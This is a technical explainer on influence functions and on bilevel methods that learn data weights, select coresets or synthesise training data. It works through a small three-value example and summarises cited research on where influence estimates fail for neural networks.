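# Influence functions and learned training data: reweighting, selection and synthesis

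## Training data, data weights and learned summaries

An influence function estimates how a trained machine-learning model would change if one of its training examples counted slightly more or less. Methods from a separate line of work change the training data by learning how much each example should count, selecting a subset of the examples, or creating new ones. They evaluate each choice by the performance of a model trained on the resulting data. Both lines of work use the same derivative, the rate at which a model's final performance changes as its training data changes.

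### Training as a weighted sum

A model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as $\theta$. A loss function $\ell(z_i;\theta)$ measures how badly the model with those parameters does on training example $z_i$. Ordinary training, as Grosse, in *Taylor Approximations*, sets it out, looks for parameters that make the average loss over all $n$ examples small. Multiplying each example's loss by a number of its own gives the weighted training loss:

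$$L(\theta, w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta)$$

The number $w_i$ is the data weight of example $i$. Setting every weight to 1 is ordinary training, and setting $w_i$ to 0 removes example $i$ from the training set (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*). A weight between 0 and 1 makes the example count less, and a weight of 2 has the same effect on the sum as a second copy of the example.

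Different weights lead training to different parameters, so the trained parameters are a function of the weights:

$$\theta^*(w) = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta, w)$$

Here "arg min" means the value of $\theta$ at which the loss is smallest.

A very small model makes this concrete. It has one parameter, $\theta$, and it predicts the number $\theta$ whatever the input. The loss on a value $y$ is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-y)^2$, and the training values are 0, 1 and 5. The parameter that minimises the weighted loss is then the weighted average of the three values:

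$$\theta^*(w) = \frac{0\cdot w_1 + 1\cdot w_2 + 5\cdot w_3}{w_1+w_2+w_3}$$

With equal weights $\theta$ is 2. Halving the weight on the 5 brings it down to 1.4.

The gradient of a loss lists its slope for each parameter, which is how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly moves the parameters a small step downhill. At a minimum the gradient is zero, though the slopes of individual examples usually are not. In the small model, a training value $y$ contributes a slope of $\theta - y$. At $\theta = 2$, the slopes for the values 0, 1 and 5 are 2, 1 and −3, so the combined downward pull from 0 and 1 equals the upward pull from 5.

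The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measure how sharply the loss curves. When the weight of one example increases slightly, the minimum moves further if the curvature is low. The Hessian of the small model is a single number, the sum of the data weights, which is 3 when all the weights are 1. A neural network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and Grosse calls it impractical to compute or store such a matrix explicitly.

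Neural networks cause a second difficulty. The loss of the small model has one minimum, so $\theta^*(w)$ is unambiguous. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* that a network with more parameters than training examples typically has infinitely many parameter settings that fit the data equally well, so the arg min does not identify a single one. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the trained parameters as the output of a particular training procedure. They fix the architecture, the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and every source of randomness, so that the same data weights always produce the same parameters. For the three-number model, the two definitions agree if training runs until it reaches the minimum. Training a large network rarely ends at an exact minimum, so the procedural definition is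 often more realistic for such networks.

### The target loss

A model can fit its training examples closely and still fail on new ones, so practitioners keep some data, called held-out data, out of training and measure performance on it. The target loss, $F(\theta)$, is the quantity that the trained model is meant to make small, usually a loss on held-out data. In the small model, the target is a single held-out value, 1, so $F(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$. With equal weights, $\theta$ is 2 and the target loss is 0.5.

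The target loss can have a different form from the training loss. $F$ only has to be differentiable, so that its slope can be computed. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models, which score a chatbot's answers roughly as a human judge would. In one experiment, the training loss is computed on pairs of answers, while the target loss measures how well the reward model ranks whole chatbots against each other.

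If the target data help determine the weights, a good score on those data is weaker evidence that the model works well, because the weights may have adapted to peculiarities of that particular set. A fair test needs examples that neither level of the optimisation has used. For their experiments on science, mathematics and programming questions, Driss and colleagues split 13,592 comparisons in half, using one half to learn the weights and the other to test the resulting model.

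### The bilevel problem

Let $u$ stand for whatever part of the training data is open to choice. Finding the best $u$ is an optimisation problem with another optimisation problem inside it:

$$\min_{u}\; F(\theta^*(u)) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(u) \in \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta, u)$$

The inner level finds the parameters by training with a given $u$. The outer level compares values of $u$ by the target loss of the resulting models. Grosse (2022), in *Bilevel Optimization*, relates this setup to a leader–follower game, in which one player moves first and the other gives the best response. Here the choice of data is the first move and the trained parameters are the response.

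The same template covers problems that have little to do with data. Vicol and colleagues list architecture search and the tuning of hyperparameters (settings such as the strength of regularisation) alongside example weights and synthetic data. Borsos, Mutný and colleagues (2021) note in *Data Summarization via Bilevel Optimization* that bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, even when both levels are linear. Nobody therefore expects an efficient method that always finds the best answer. Trial and error also takes a lot of compute, since every candidate $u$ requires a training run.

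Most methods therefore use a gradient to improve $u$. The hypergradient is the derivative of the target loss with respect to $u$, taken through the whole of training. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) call it the metagradient in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, and many later papers use the same name. If $u$ has a hundred thousand components, the hypergradient gives a direction of improvement for all of them at once, whereas trial and error would have to change them one at a time.

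### Weights, subsets and invented examples

In the most direct version of the problem, $u$ is the vector of data weights, with one non-negative number for each of the $n$ training examples. Such weights are useful when data is plentiful but uneven in quality or relevance. Driss and colleagues had 155,577 human judgements about which of two chatbot answers was better, collected from users of the Arena platform, and wanted a reward model for scientific and technical questions. They learned a weight for each judgement rather than writing rules for recognising a good example. With these weights, the loss on unseen technical questions was 0.578, which was 15% lower than with equal weights. They also tried methods that score each example and keep only the highest-scoring ones, and the best of these reached 0.619. A weight vector doesn't make the dataset smaller unless some of the weights reach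 zero.

Choosing a subset is the same problem with the weights restricted to 0 and 1, so the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes data selection as a hard version of reweighting. *DataFlex* (2026) credits Zhao and colleagues with a formal account that also covers data mixing, where all the examples from one domain share a weight. Engstrom and colleagues observe that a pool of $n$ examples has $2^n$ possible subsets, which for the Arena judgements is a number with more than 46,000 digits. There is also no gradient with respect to a weight that can only be 0 or 1, which makes the best subset harder to find.

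The usual remedy is to let the weights vary continuously during optimisation. *BLADE* (2026), a method for language models, selects individual tokens (the word fragments such models read). Each weight can take any value from 0 to 1, and the share of the data to keep fixes their total. The update rule then keeps the tokens with the best scores and gives the rest a weight of 0. Other methods treat the fractional weights as probabilities and draw a subset at random. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cautions that even when the probabilities are good, a particular subset drawn from them may not be.

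A coreset is a small subset of real examples, usually weighted, that replaces the full training set. Borsos and colleagues limit the size of the support, the set of examples with a weight above zero, but let the weights in it take any non-negative value, so one retained example can count for many discarded ones. Their outer loss is the loss on the full training set, whereas Driss and colleagues use a separate target set. The choice of outer loss determines what a coreset preserves, as the three-number model shows. Suppose that only two of the three training values can be kept. If the target is the held-out value 1 and the two must have equal weight, the best pair is 0 and 1, which gives a $\theta$ of 0.5 and a target loss of 0.125. If the aim is to do well on all three training values, $\theta$ should stay at 2, and the pair 0 and 5 achieves that exactly with weights of 3 and 2.

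People want coresets mainly because computer memory or the time of experts who label examples is scarce. A small random sample would also save memory, but Borsos and colleagues point out that it will probably miss rare events that strongly affect the loss. They removed half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and two thirds of SVHN, a collection of house-number images, and lost less than 0.05% in test accuracy. A subset can also train a better model than the full pool does. Engstrom and colleagues report such a case for Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, when they chose the examples for teaching it to follow instructions.

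The outer level can also control the content of the training examples. In dataset distillation, $u$ is the content of a small synthetic training set (for images, the pixel values), and the outer loss is usually the loss on the original data. In *Dataset Distillation*, Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018) replaced the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 10 synthetic images, one per digit. A network trained on these 10 images reached 94% accuracy, compared with 99% for the real data. The 94% result requires starting the network from the same initial parameters used in the optimisation. For networks with unknown random initial parameters, 100 synthetic images gave 80% accuracy.

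Invented examples do not have to resemble real ones. In the small model a synthetic set consisting of −40 and 42 puts $\theta$ at 1 and brings the target loss to zero, although neither number is anywhere near the training values. This freedom is part of the reason why distilled sets can be so small: Wang and colleagues note that subset methods need many more examples per category, partly because their images have to be real. (Usage varies. *Iteration Complexity of Frank-Wolfe and Its Variants for Bilevel Optimization* (2026) applies the name "data distillation" to a weighting of real examples under a budget, which is much closer to a coreset.)

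According to *Difficulty-guided Sampling* (2026), the advantages of a distilled set include shorter training, lower storage and transmission requirements, and less direct exposure of the original data. However, *SoK* (2025), a review of ways to minimise the data used in machine learning, finds no formal guarantee that an adversary cannot infer private information from distilled examples, unless the method includes an explicit privacy constraint.

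Words do not vary continuously as pixels do, so text needs a different approach. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) train a second language model to write the examples. They reward it for texts whose data weights have a favourable derivative, meaning that a slightly higher weight would improve the target. In one demonstration, this model paraphrased Wikipedia articles so that training GPT-2, an older language model, on the paraphrases embedded a QR code in GPT-2's parameters.

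### Whether a summary identifies the data that mattered

Weight vectors, coresets and synthetic sets are learned summaries that an optimiser produces to stand in for a larger training set. They can also seem to be evidence about that larger set. A high weight, or a place in a coreset of a few hundred examples, can look like a sign that an example is good. Driss and colleagues encourage this reading when they propose to infer the usefulness of data from the learning process. Synthetic examples are harder to interpret this way because none corresponds to a particular real example, but people still study distilled images to see what a network needs to learn about a category.

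Influence functions and methods that learn data weights or summaries seem to use the same derivative, but a learned summary may not show which data mattered. Grosse defines the influence of a training example as the hypergradient with respect to its data weight, evaluated where every weight is 1, and adds that the same algorithm works when the outer variable is a training image. *BLADE* likewise describes influence as a snapshot of the hypergradient at uniform weights. An optimiser that learns weights starts from that snapshot, takes a step, recomputes the derivative and steps again. Each step is chosen only to lower the target loss, so the optimisation doesn't reward weights for accurately reflecting each example's contribution.

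## What an influence function measures

Statisticians studied the effect of single observations on a fitted model long before anyone trained large neural networks. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) treats an estimator, such as the average or the median, as a function of the data's distribution and studies its first derivative. This derivative gives the effect of adding a little data at a particular value. As that value becomes more extreme, the effect grows without limit for the average but stays bounded for the median, so a few bad observations distort the median less.

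Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of how much each data point contributes to a least-squares fit. Cook and Weisberg (1982), in *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, described ways to use the influence curve to base such diagnostics on small changes in an observation's weight. Cook (1986) later suspected that the curve was "more of a hindrance than a help" for this purpose. The datasets were small, and an experiment Cook and Weisberg published in 1980 had 24 observations and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method into modern machine learning. One of their models, a handwritten-digit classifier, had 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters.

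### Deriving the formula

The derivation starts from the condition that the gradient of the weighted training loss is zero at its minimum:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta^*(w)) = 0$$

If the weight of example $i$ changes slightly, the minimum moves, and the gradient at the new minimum is zero again. The left-hand side therefore stays at zero as $w_i$ changes, so its derivative with respect to $w_i$ is also zero. The weight affects the sum in two ways. It multiplies the gradient of example $i$, and it shifts $\theta^*$, which alters every gradient in the sum. Differentiating gives one term for each effect:

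$$\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta^*) + H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dw_i} = 0$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the weighted training loss. Solving for the change in the parameters gives:

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{dw_i} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta^*)$$

The target loss depends on the weights only through the parameters, so by the chain rule its derivative is the slope of $F$ multiplied by this change:

$$\frac{dF}{dw_i} = -\nabla F(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta^*)$$

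When every weight is 1, this number is the influence of example $i$, and it is one component of the hypergradient with respect to the data weights. The same steps give the effect of changing an example's content instead of its weight, and methods for synthetic data use this effect.

The gradient $\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta^*)$ describes the pull of example $i$ on the parameters. If the model fits an example perfectly, this gradient is zero, and so is the example's influence. In the three-number model, a fourth value of 2 would have no influence because the average would still be 2. The inverse Hessian converts the pull into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where such a change raises the loss on the other examples only slightly. The gradient of $F$ then determines whether the change raises or lowers the target loss.

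Koh and Liang tested whether the formula needs all of these factors, using a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the factor that reflects how badly the model fits each training image, the scores overstated the influence of many images. Many of the training images that hurt the model's recognition of a test image of a 7 were also 7s, but without the inverse Hessian, every 7 seemed to help and every 1 seemed to hurt. Influence can therefore differ a lot from visual similarity. In another experiment, some of the training images that most helped a network recognise a fish were of dogs.

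Influence scores differ in sign and scale between papers, so a positive score on a loss can mark a harmful example in one paper and a helpful one in another. Koh and Liang minimise the average loss, so their Hessian is smaller by a factor of $n$ and their scores are $n$ times the derivative above. They multiply a score by $-1/n$ to predict the effect of removing an example. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) uses the summed loss, as here, but reverses the sign, so that influence on the parameters is the predicted effect of dropping the example.

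### From a small change to a removal

In the three-number model, $\theta$ is 2, the Hessian is 3, and the slope of the target loss at that point is 1. The influence of a training value $y$ is therefore $-(2-y)/3$. Removing an example lowers its weight by 1, so the predicted effect of removal is the influence with its sign reversed.

| Training value | Influence | Predicted change in target loss on removal | $\theta$ after removal | Actual change |
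|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.667 | +0.667 | 3 | +1.5 |
| 1 | −0.333 | +0.333 | 2.5 | +0.625 |
| 5 | +1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.375 |

All three predictions have the right sign, but their sizes are wrong. The 5 has the largest influence, yet removing it changes the target loss the least.

Part of the error comes from the Hessian, which falls from 3 to 2 when a value is removed from the training set, so $\theta$ moves 1.5 times as far as the formula predicts. The rest comes from the curvature of the target loss. As the weight on the 5 falls, $\theta$ falls too, reaching the target of 1 when the weight is 0.25. Lowering the weight further moves $\theta$ past the target, and the loss rises again.

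The formula is much more accurate for a small change. When the weight on the 5 is lowered from 1 to 0.99, the predicted reduction in the target loss is 0.01 and the actual reduction is 0.00998. Removing a single 5 would have exactly this effect if the training set contained 100 copies of each value. Removing an example is a small change when many other examples constrain the parameters in the same way.

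Large models often lack that protection, because one example may supply much of the curvature in some direction. Rubinstein and Hopkins correct for this by dividing the influence on the parameters by $1-h$, where $h$ is the example's leverage, a measure of its share of the curvature. In the small model $h$ is 1/3, so the correction gives the missing factor of 1.5. The correction has this simple form for generalised linear models, such as logistic regression. In one experiment they added a picture of a car labelled "truck" to the training set of such a model and predicted the effect of removing it. The ordinary formula tended to underestimate the effect, and the corrected one came much closer. The two formulas agreed when the examples far outnumbered the parameters or when regularisation was strong. Removing many examples at once introduces further errors, because their effects interact.

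A leave-one-out test measures such errors directly. Researchers remove one example, retrain the model and record the actual change in the target loss, called the leave-one-out effect. They repeat this for many examples and compare the results with the predictions, usually by correlation. When Koh and Liang ran the test for the 500 most influential images of their digit classifier, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. The predictions were less accurate for a linear classifier with a loss made of two straight pieces, because straight lines have no curvature to measure. When they computed influence with a slightly smoothed version of that loss, the correlation rose to 0.95.

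Koh and Liang also tried a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters. Training had not converged after 500,000 iterations, but the correlation was still 0.86. The test somewhat favored the method, because they tested only the 100 most influential examples, whose effects are the easiest to tell apart, and retrained each model for 30,000 steps from its existing parameters instead of from scratch.

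Influence can be useful even when nobody needs an exact prediction. Koh and Liang trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. The data included 24 young children, 3 of whom had been readmitted. After they removed 20 of the 21 children who had not been readmitted, the model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four remaining children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patients. The problem was harder to see in the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child.

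### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that the Hessian is invertible. Neural networks often meet none of these conditions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the formula is then undefined.

To see why, suppose the small model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and predicts $a+b$. Every pair that adds up to 2 now minimises the training loss. All four entries of the Hessian are 3, so it has no inverse. Raising $a$ and lowering $b$ by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine how far the parameters move in that direction. In such cases, according to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), the optimal parameters have no unique response to a change in the weights.

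The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian before inverting it. When $\lambda$ is small, the change in $a+b$ under the damped formula is almost the same as the change in $\theta$ in the one-parameter model. Researchers also often replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative curvature when the loss is a convex function of the model's outputs. Large models require further approximations to the inverse.

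Stopping early causes a different problem. Suppose training of the one-parameter model stops at $\theta = 1.5$, on its way up to 2. If someone then removes the 1 and trains to the end, $\theta$ rises to 2.5, but half of that rise would have happened without the removal, because training continued. A leave-one-out test that retrains for longer than the original run therefore mixes the effect of the removal with the effect of the extra training.

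### What influence estimates approximate instead

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) measures how much each violation contributes to the mismatch. The paper starts with full retraining from the original initialisation and changes one thing at a time until it reaches the influence estimate. For two of the paper's networks, the table gives the average distance between the model's outputs before and after each change.

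| Component | What changes | Image classifier (FashionMNIST) | Small language model (Penn Treebank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining continues from the trained parameters instead of starting again | 2.968 | 57.926 |
| Proximity gap | A penalty, equivalent to damping, keeps the parameters near their old values | 0.385 | 30.756 |
| Non-convergence gap | The model's own earlier outputs replace the original training targets | 0.408 | 61.675 |
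| Linearisation error | A first-order approximation replaces the actual optimisation | 0.000 | 5.002 |
| Solver error | An approximate calculation replaces the exact matrix inverse | 0.007 | 3.316 |

For logistic regression, all five components were zero to three decimal places. In the neural networks, most of the mismatch came from the three gaps, which concern the kind of retraining used for comparison. The errors in the calculation itself were much smaller.

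Bae and colleagues therefore compared influence estimates with a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped. The PBRF is the solution to the following problem, given here with sums in place of the averages in the original:

$$\arg\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{j=1}^{n} D_j\big(f(\theta,x_j),\,f(\theta^s,x_j)\big)\; -\; \epsilon\,\ell(z_i;\theta)\; +\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

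Here $f(\theta,x_j)$ is the model's output on training input $x_j$, and $D_j$ measures how far that output has moved from its earlier value. $D_j$ is the Bregman divergence of the loss, which is the loss minus its straight-line approximation at the old output. When the loss is half the squared error, $D_j$ is half the squared distance between the old and new outputs. The middle term rewards a higher loss on example $i$, where $\epsilon = 1$ corresponds to removal, and the last term is the damping penalty. The solution is a model that has unlearned example $i$ with as little change as possible to its other predictions and its parameters.

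When $\epsilon$ is 0, the solution is $\theta^s$, whether or not training had converged, so any change from it is due to the removal. In the small model stopped at 1.5, removing the 1 raises the undamped solution to 1.75. This rise of 0.25 comes only from removing the 1's gradient at 1.5.

Bae and colleagues compared the PBRF with ordinary retraining by training five networks on a tenth of MNIST and removing randomly chosen examples one at a time. Across the networks, the correlation between influence estimates and actual changes in test loss ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 after a cold start (retraining from the original initialisation) and from −0.28 to 0.51 after a warm start (continuing from the trained parameters). The correlation with the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Each correlation is rough because the experiments used only 20 removals per network, but the difference between the PBRF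 and retraining results is large.

Some of this agreement follows from the definition. With damping and the Gauss–Newton matrix, the influence formula is exactly the first-order approximation to the PBRF, so the two can differ only through linearisation and solver errors. A further experiment by Bae and colleagues gives the explanation more independent support. They continued training twice, once with the example and once without it, and took the difference, which largely cancels the effect of training for longer. On four datasets, this difference had correlations of 0.52 to 0.92 with influence estimates, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for an ordinary warm start.

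The PBRF can adequately replace retraining for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled data. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of their MNIST training images, then used the PBRF to rank every image by how removing it would affect the loss on that same image. The top 20% contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. Influence functions were also useful for this task. But a developer who wants to know how a new model trained without some example would behave needs the effect of retraining, and the PBRF can differ greatly from that. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a classical response to the formula's unrealistic assumptions.

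### Influence when training is random

The initial parameters and the order of the training examples are random, so two runs on the same data usually produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) therefore treats a trained model as a draw from a distribution and studies how removing an example changes that distribution.

Even if we fix every source of randomness, as Chen and colleagues do, the effect of removing a training example can still be hard to predict. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that a tiny change in the data can lead training to a distant region of parameter space. With a fixed batch size, removing one example can also change the training step at which others appear.

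This randomness may also explain poor leave-one-out results. Removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of trained models only slightly, while separate runs can differ a lot. Mlodozeniec and colleagues predicted model outputs using unrolling, which computes the derivative by differentiating through the training steps. For individual models, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero. When they averaged over many random seeds, the predicted and actual means were clearly correlated. They conclude that the leave-one-out test is noisy but not invalid.

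Unrolling is closely related to the influence formula. Let $r_t$ be the derivative of the parameters with respect to $w_i$ after $t$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\eta$. Each training step updates it as follows:

$$r_{t+1} = r_t - \eta\,\big(H_t\,r_t + \nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_t)\big)$$

The update stops changing $r$ when the bracket is zero, which is the equation that gave $d\theta^*/dw_i$ above. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this for training on random batches. They show that $r$ approaches the influence formula plus a component along directions in which the loss is flat, provided that the step sizes shrink suitably, training approaches a local minimum (there can be many), and some further technical conditions hold. The flat component depends on the history of the run, and the influence formula omits it. On a small regression task, predicting the strength of concrete,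 this component barely affected the predictions, and the correlation between unrolling and influence reached about 90% late in training.

A second theorem in the same paper assumes that the final parameters are random draws concentrated where the training loss is lowest. Under this assumption, when one example's weight changes slightly, shifting each draw by its influence best approximates the new distribution.

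These results make the formula less dependent on a single minimum, but they don't cover a network that stops well before convergence, which the PBRF describes better. They also concern small changes in weight, so they don't guarantee accurate predictions for full removals. To test removals more directly, researchers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, removed the 5,000 training images that had the most harmful influence scores, and retrained. Accuracy improved when the scores came from a single model with the same seed, and improved more, on average, when the scores were averaged over ten seeds.

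Looking at the whole distribution of predictions across training runs can also reveal effects that the average hides. In a small artificial regression problem, removing one training point changed the average prediction most. Removing its neighbour changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run.

### The linear datamodeling score

Because the effect of one removal is so hard to detect, many researchers now test influence scores on larger changes to the training set. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced the linear datamodeling score for this purpose. They draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data, each containing the same fraction of the examples, and train a model on each. For each subset, the prediction is the sum of the scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation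 $\rho$ between the actual outputs, here the target loss, and the predictions:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{F(\theta^*(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\;\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

Park and colleagues compute the score for each test example and report the average. They estimate that 100 to 500 trained models are enough. In their experiments on standard image and language tasks, influence-function estimates for neural networks scored well below the best methods.

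Adding up separate scores can work very well, even though training examples interact. *Datamodels* (2022), which inspired the test, trained many networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and fitted one score per training example directly to the results. The sums of these scores predicted the average outputs of networks trained on new subsets almost perfectly. For such networks, much of the shortfall of influence functions must therefore come from the scores themselves rather than from adding them up. Fitting scores this way can require tens or hundreds of thousands of trained models, so it is seldom a practical alternative.

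A high linear datamodeling score doesn't imply that the predicted effect sizes are right. In the three-number model, the sums of influences put the three subsets of two values in the correct order, so the score is 1, the maximum. Yet the predicted effects of removal were wrong by factors of roughly two to three. The score also depends on the size of the subsets. With one value in each subset, training on the value 1 gives the lowest target loss, but the influences predict that training on the value 0 will, and the score drops to 0.5.

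## Learning data weights by following influence

The influence formula can be derived for any data weights, provided that the training loss has a unique minimum with an invertible Hessian. To find better weights, one can therefore compute the influences at the current weights, adjust each weight a little in the direction that lowers the target loss, and repeat.

### The hypergradient is a list of influences

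Let $h(w) = F(\theta^*(w))$ be the target loss after training with weights $w$. The influence of example $i$ at those weights is the rate at which the target loss changes when a small extra amount $\epsilon$ of that example's loss enters the training loss. But adding $\epsilon\,\ell(z_i;\theta)$ to the weighted sum gives exactly the sum in which $w_i$ is larger by $\epsilon$. If $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, then

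$$\text{influence of } i \text{ at } w \;=\; \frac{d}{d\epsilon}\,h(w+\epsilon e_i)\Big|_{\epsilon=0} \;=\; \frac{\partial h}{\partial w_i}(w)$$

and the right-hand side is component $i$ of the hypergradient. That is the whole proof.

Ivanova and Ablin (2023), in *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization*, reach the same place from the optimisation side. They differentiate the target loss with respect to all the weights at once and obtain, for each example,

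$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial w_i} = -\big\langle \nabla\ell(z_i;\theta^*),\; H(w)^{-1}\,\nabla F(\theta^*)\big\rangle$$

which is the influence formula with the Hessian taken at the current weights. Ivanova and Ablin assume that every example's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Logistic regression with a squared penalty on the parameters qualifies, and a neural network generally doesn't.

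The angle brackets denote an inner product, so Ivanova and Ablin read the formula as a measure of alignment. If an example's gradient points the same way as the target gradient, training on that example tends to reduce the target loss. The derivative is then negative, and gradient descent raises the example's weight. The inverse Hessian makes agreement count for more in directions where the training loss is flat. The vector $H(w)^{-1}\nabla F$ is the difficult part of the calculation, but it is the same for every example, so it is computed only once per step, however many weights there are.

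Researchers noticed the connection early. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) followed Koh and Liang in perturbing the weights of training examples. At each training step, they gave more weight to examples whose descent direction resembled that of a validation set. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) states the connection explicitly, including for training losses that are already weighted. It adjusts the weights using each example's influence on several groups in the target data, to improve performance on the worst-served group.

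### One step, and why the next needs new influences

In the three-number model, the influences of the values 0, 1 and 5 at equal weights are −0.667, −0.333 and +1. A gradient step subtracts a fixed multiple $\eta$ of each influence from the corresponding weight:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial w_i}$$

With $\eta = 0.5$, the new weights are 1.333, 1.167 and 0.5. Training with them gives $\theta = 3.667/3 = 1.222$, and the target loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.025.

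The influences predicted a fall of 0.778, which is impossible because the loss was only 0.5 and can't go below zero. As with removals, the derivative is only reliable for small changes. The direction was still good, and a second step can correct the first if it uses influences computed at the new weights. These are −0.091, −0.016 and +0.280. They are smaller because $\theta$ is now close to the target, where the target loss has a gentler slope. The value 0 used to have twice the influence of the value 1 and now has more than five times as much, because a $\theta$ of 1.222 already nearly fits the 1.

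| Step | Weight on 0 | Weight on 1 | Weight on 5 | $\theta$ | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| First step | 1.333 | 1.167 | 0.5 | 1.222 | 0.025 |
| Second step, new influences | 1.379 | 1.175 | 0.360 | 1.021 | 0.0002 |
| Second step, old influences | 1.667 | 1.333 | 0 | 0.444 | 0.154 |

A second step that reuses the old influences removes the 5 altogether and makes the target loss six times as large as it was after the first step. The 5 was harmful at a weight of 1, but at a weight of 0.36 it usefully balances the 0.

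Another step with the old influences would push the weight on the 5 below zero, and a negative weight would reward fitting an example badly. One remedy is to set negative weights to zero after each step. Ivanova and Ablin instead use mirror descent, which multiplies each weight by $\exp(-\eta\,\partial h/\partial w_i)$ and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Without a separate penalty on the parameters, the rescaling doesn't change the trained model, because doubling every weight doubles the training loss everywhere and leaves its minimum in the same place.

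They tried this procedure on a regression problem with two clusters of training points, each following its own linear relationship. The target data came only from the first cluster. With equal weights, the trained model was a compromise that matched neither relationship. After exact hypergradient steps, most of the second cluster's weights were close to zero and the first cluster's weights were nearly equal, as hoped. An algebraic formula gave the trained parameters for any weights in this problem, so retraining after each step took almost no compute. For larger models, people usually update the data weights and parameters together from a warm start. In the same experiment, that shortcut left only a few points with any weight.

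### Choosing a subset one example at a time

A coreset needs most of its weights to be exactly zero. The obvious greedy approach would try each remaining example in turn, find the best weights with that example included, and keep whichever gave the lowest loss. Borsos and colleagues point out that even this is too expensive, since every candidate poses a bilevel problem of its own. Their algorithm uses the hypergradient to choose the candidate instead:

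1. Start with one random example and give it a weight of 1.
2. Adjust the weights of the chosen examples, using hypergradient steps, until the outer loss reaches a local minimum.
3. Compute the hypergradient for every example in the full dataset, including those whose weight is zero, and add the one with the most negative component.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the coreset has the required size, then adjust the weights a final time.

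An example with zero weight has no effect on the current model, but it can still have an influence, which is the effect of starting to include it. The Hessian used to calculate this influence comes from the coreset alone. Borsos and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that step 3 always picks the most influential example if the training loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex. They reverse the sign of influence, so their rule looks for the largest value. The proof applies the identity above at weights that are mostly zero.

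In the three-number model, let the outer loss be the loss on all three training values, as in the earlier coreset example. If the random start is the value 0, then $\theta$ is 0, the slope of the outer loss is −6 and the Hessian is 1. The influence of a value $y$ is $-6y$, so the algorithm adds the 5, with influence −30, rather than the 1, with influence −6. Adjusting the weights then gives the same coreset as in the earlier example, with $\theta$ at 2. Starting from the 1 would give a different pair that does equally well, 1 and 5 weighted 3 to 1.

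Adding an example is a large change when the coreset is small, so the example's influence can be a poor estimate of how much it will eventually help. Reoptimising the weights in step 2 partly corrects a bad choice, but the most it can do is give that example a very low weight.

Borsos and colleagues also looked for sparse weights without adding examples one by one. They fixed the sum of the weights at 1 and penalised $\sum_i\sqrt{w_i}$, which is smallest when all the weight is on one example. The standard penalty in statistics, the sum of the weights, usually pushes many of them to zero, but here dividing every weight by a thousand would reduce that penalty without changing the model. Logistic regression on features computed from CIFAR-10 matched its full-data accuracy when trained on a weighted coreset found with the square-root penalty, which contained 8% of the data.

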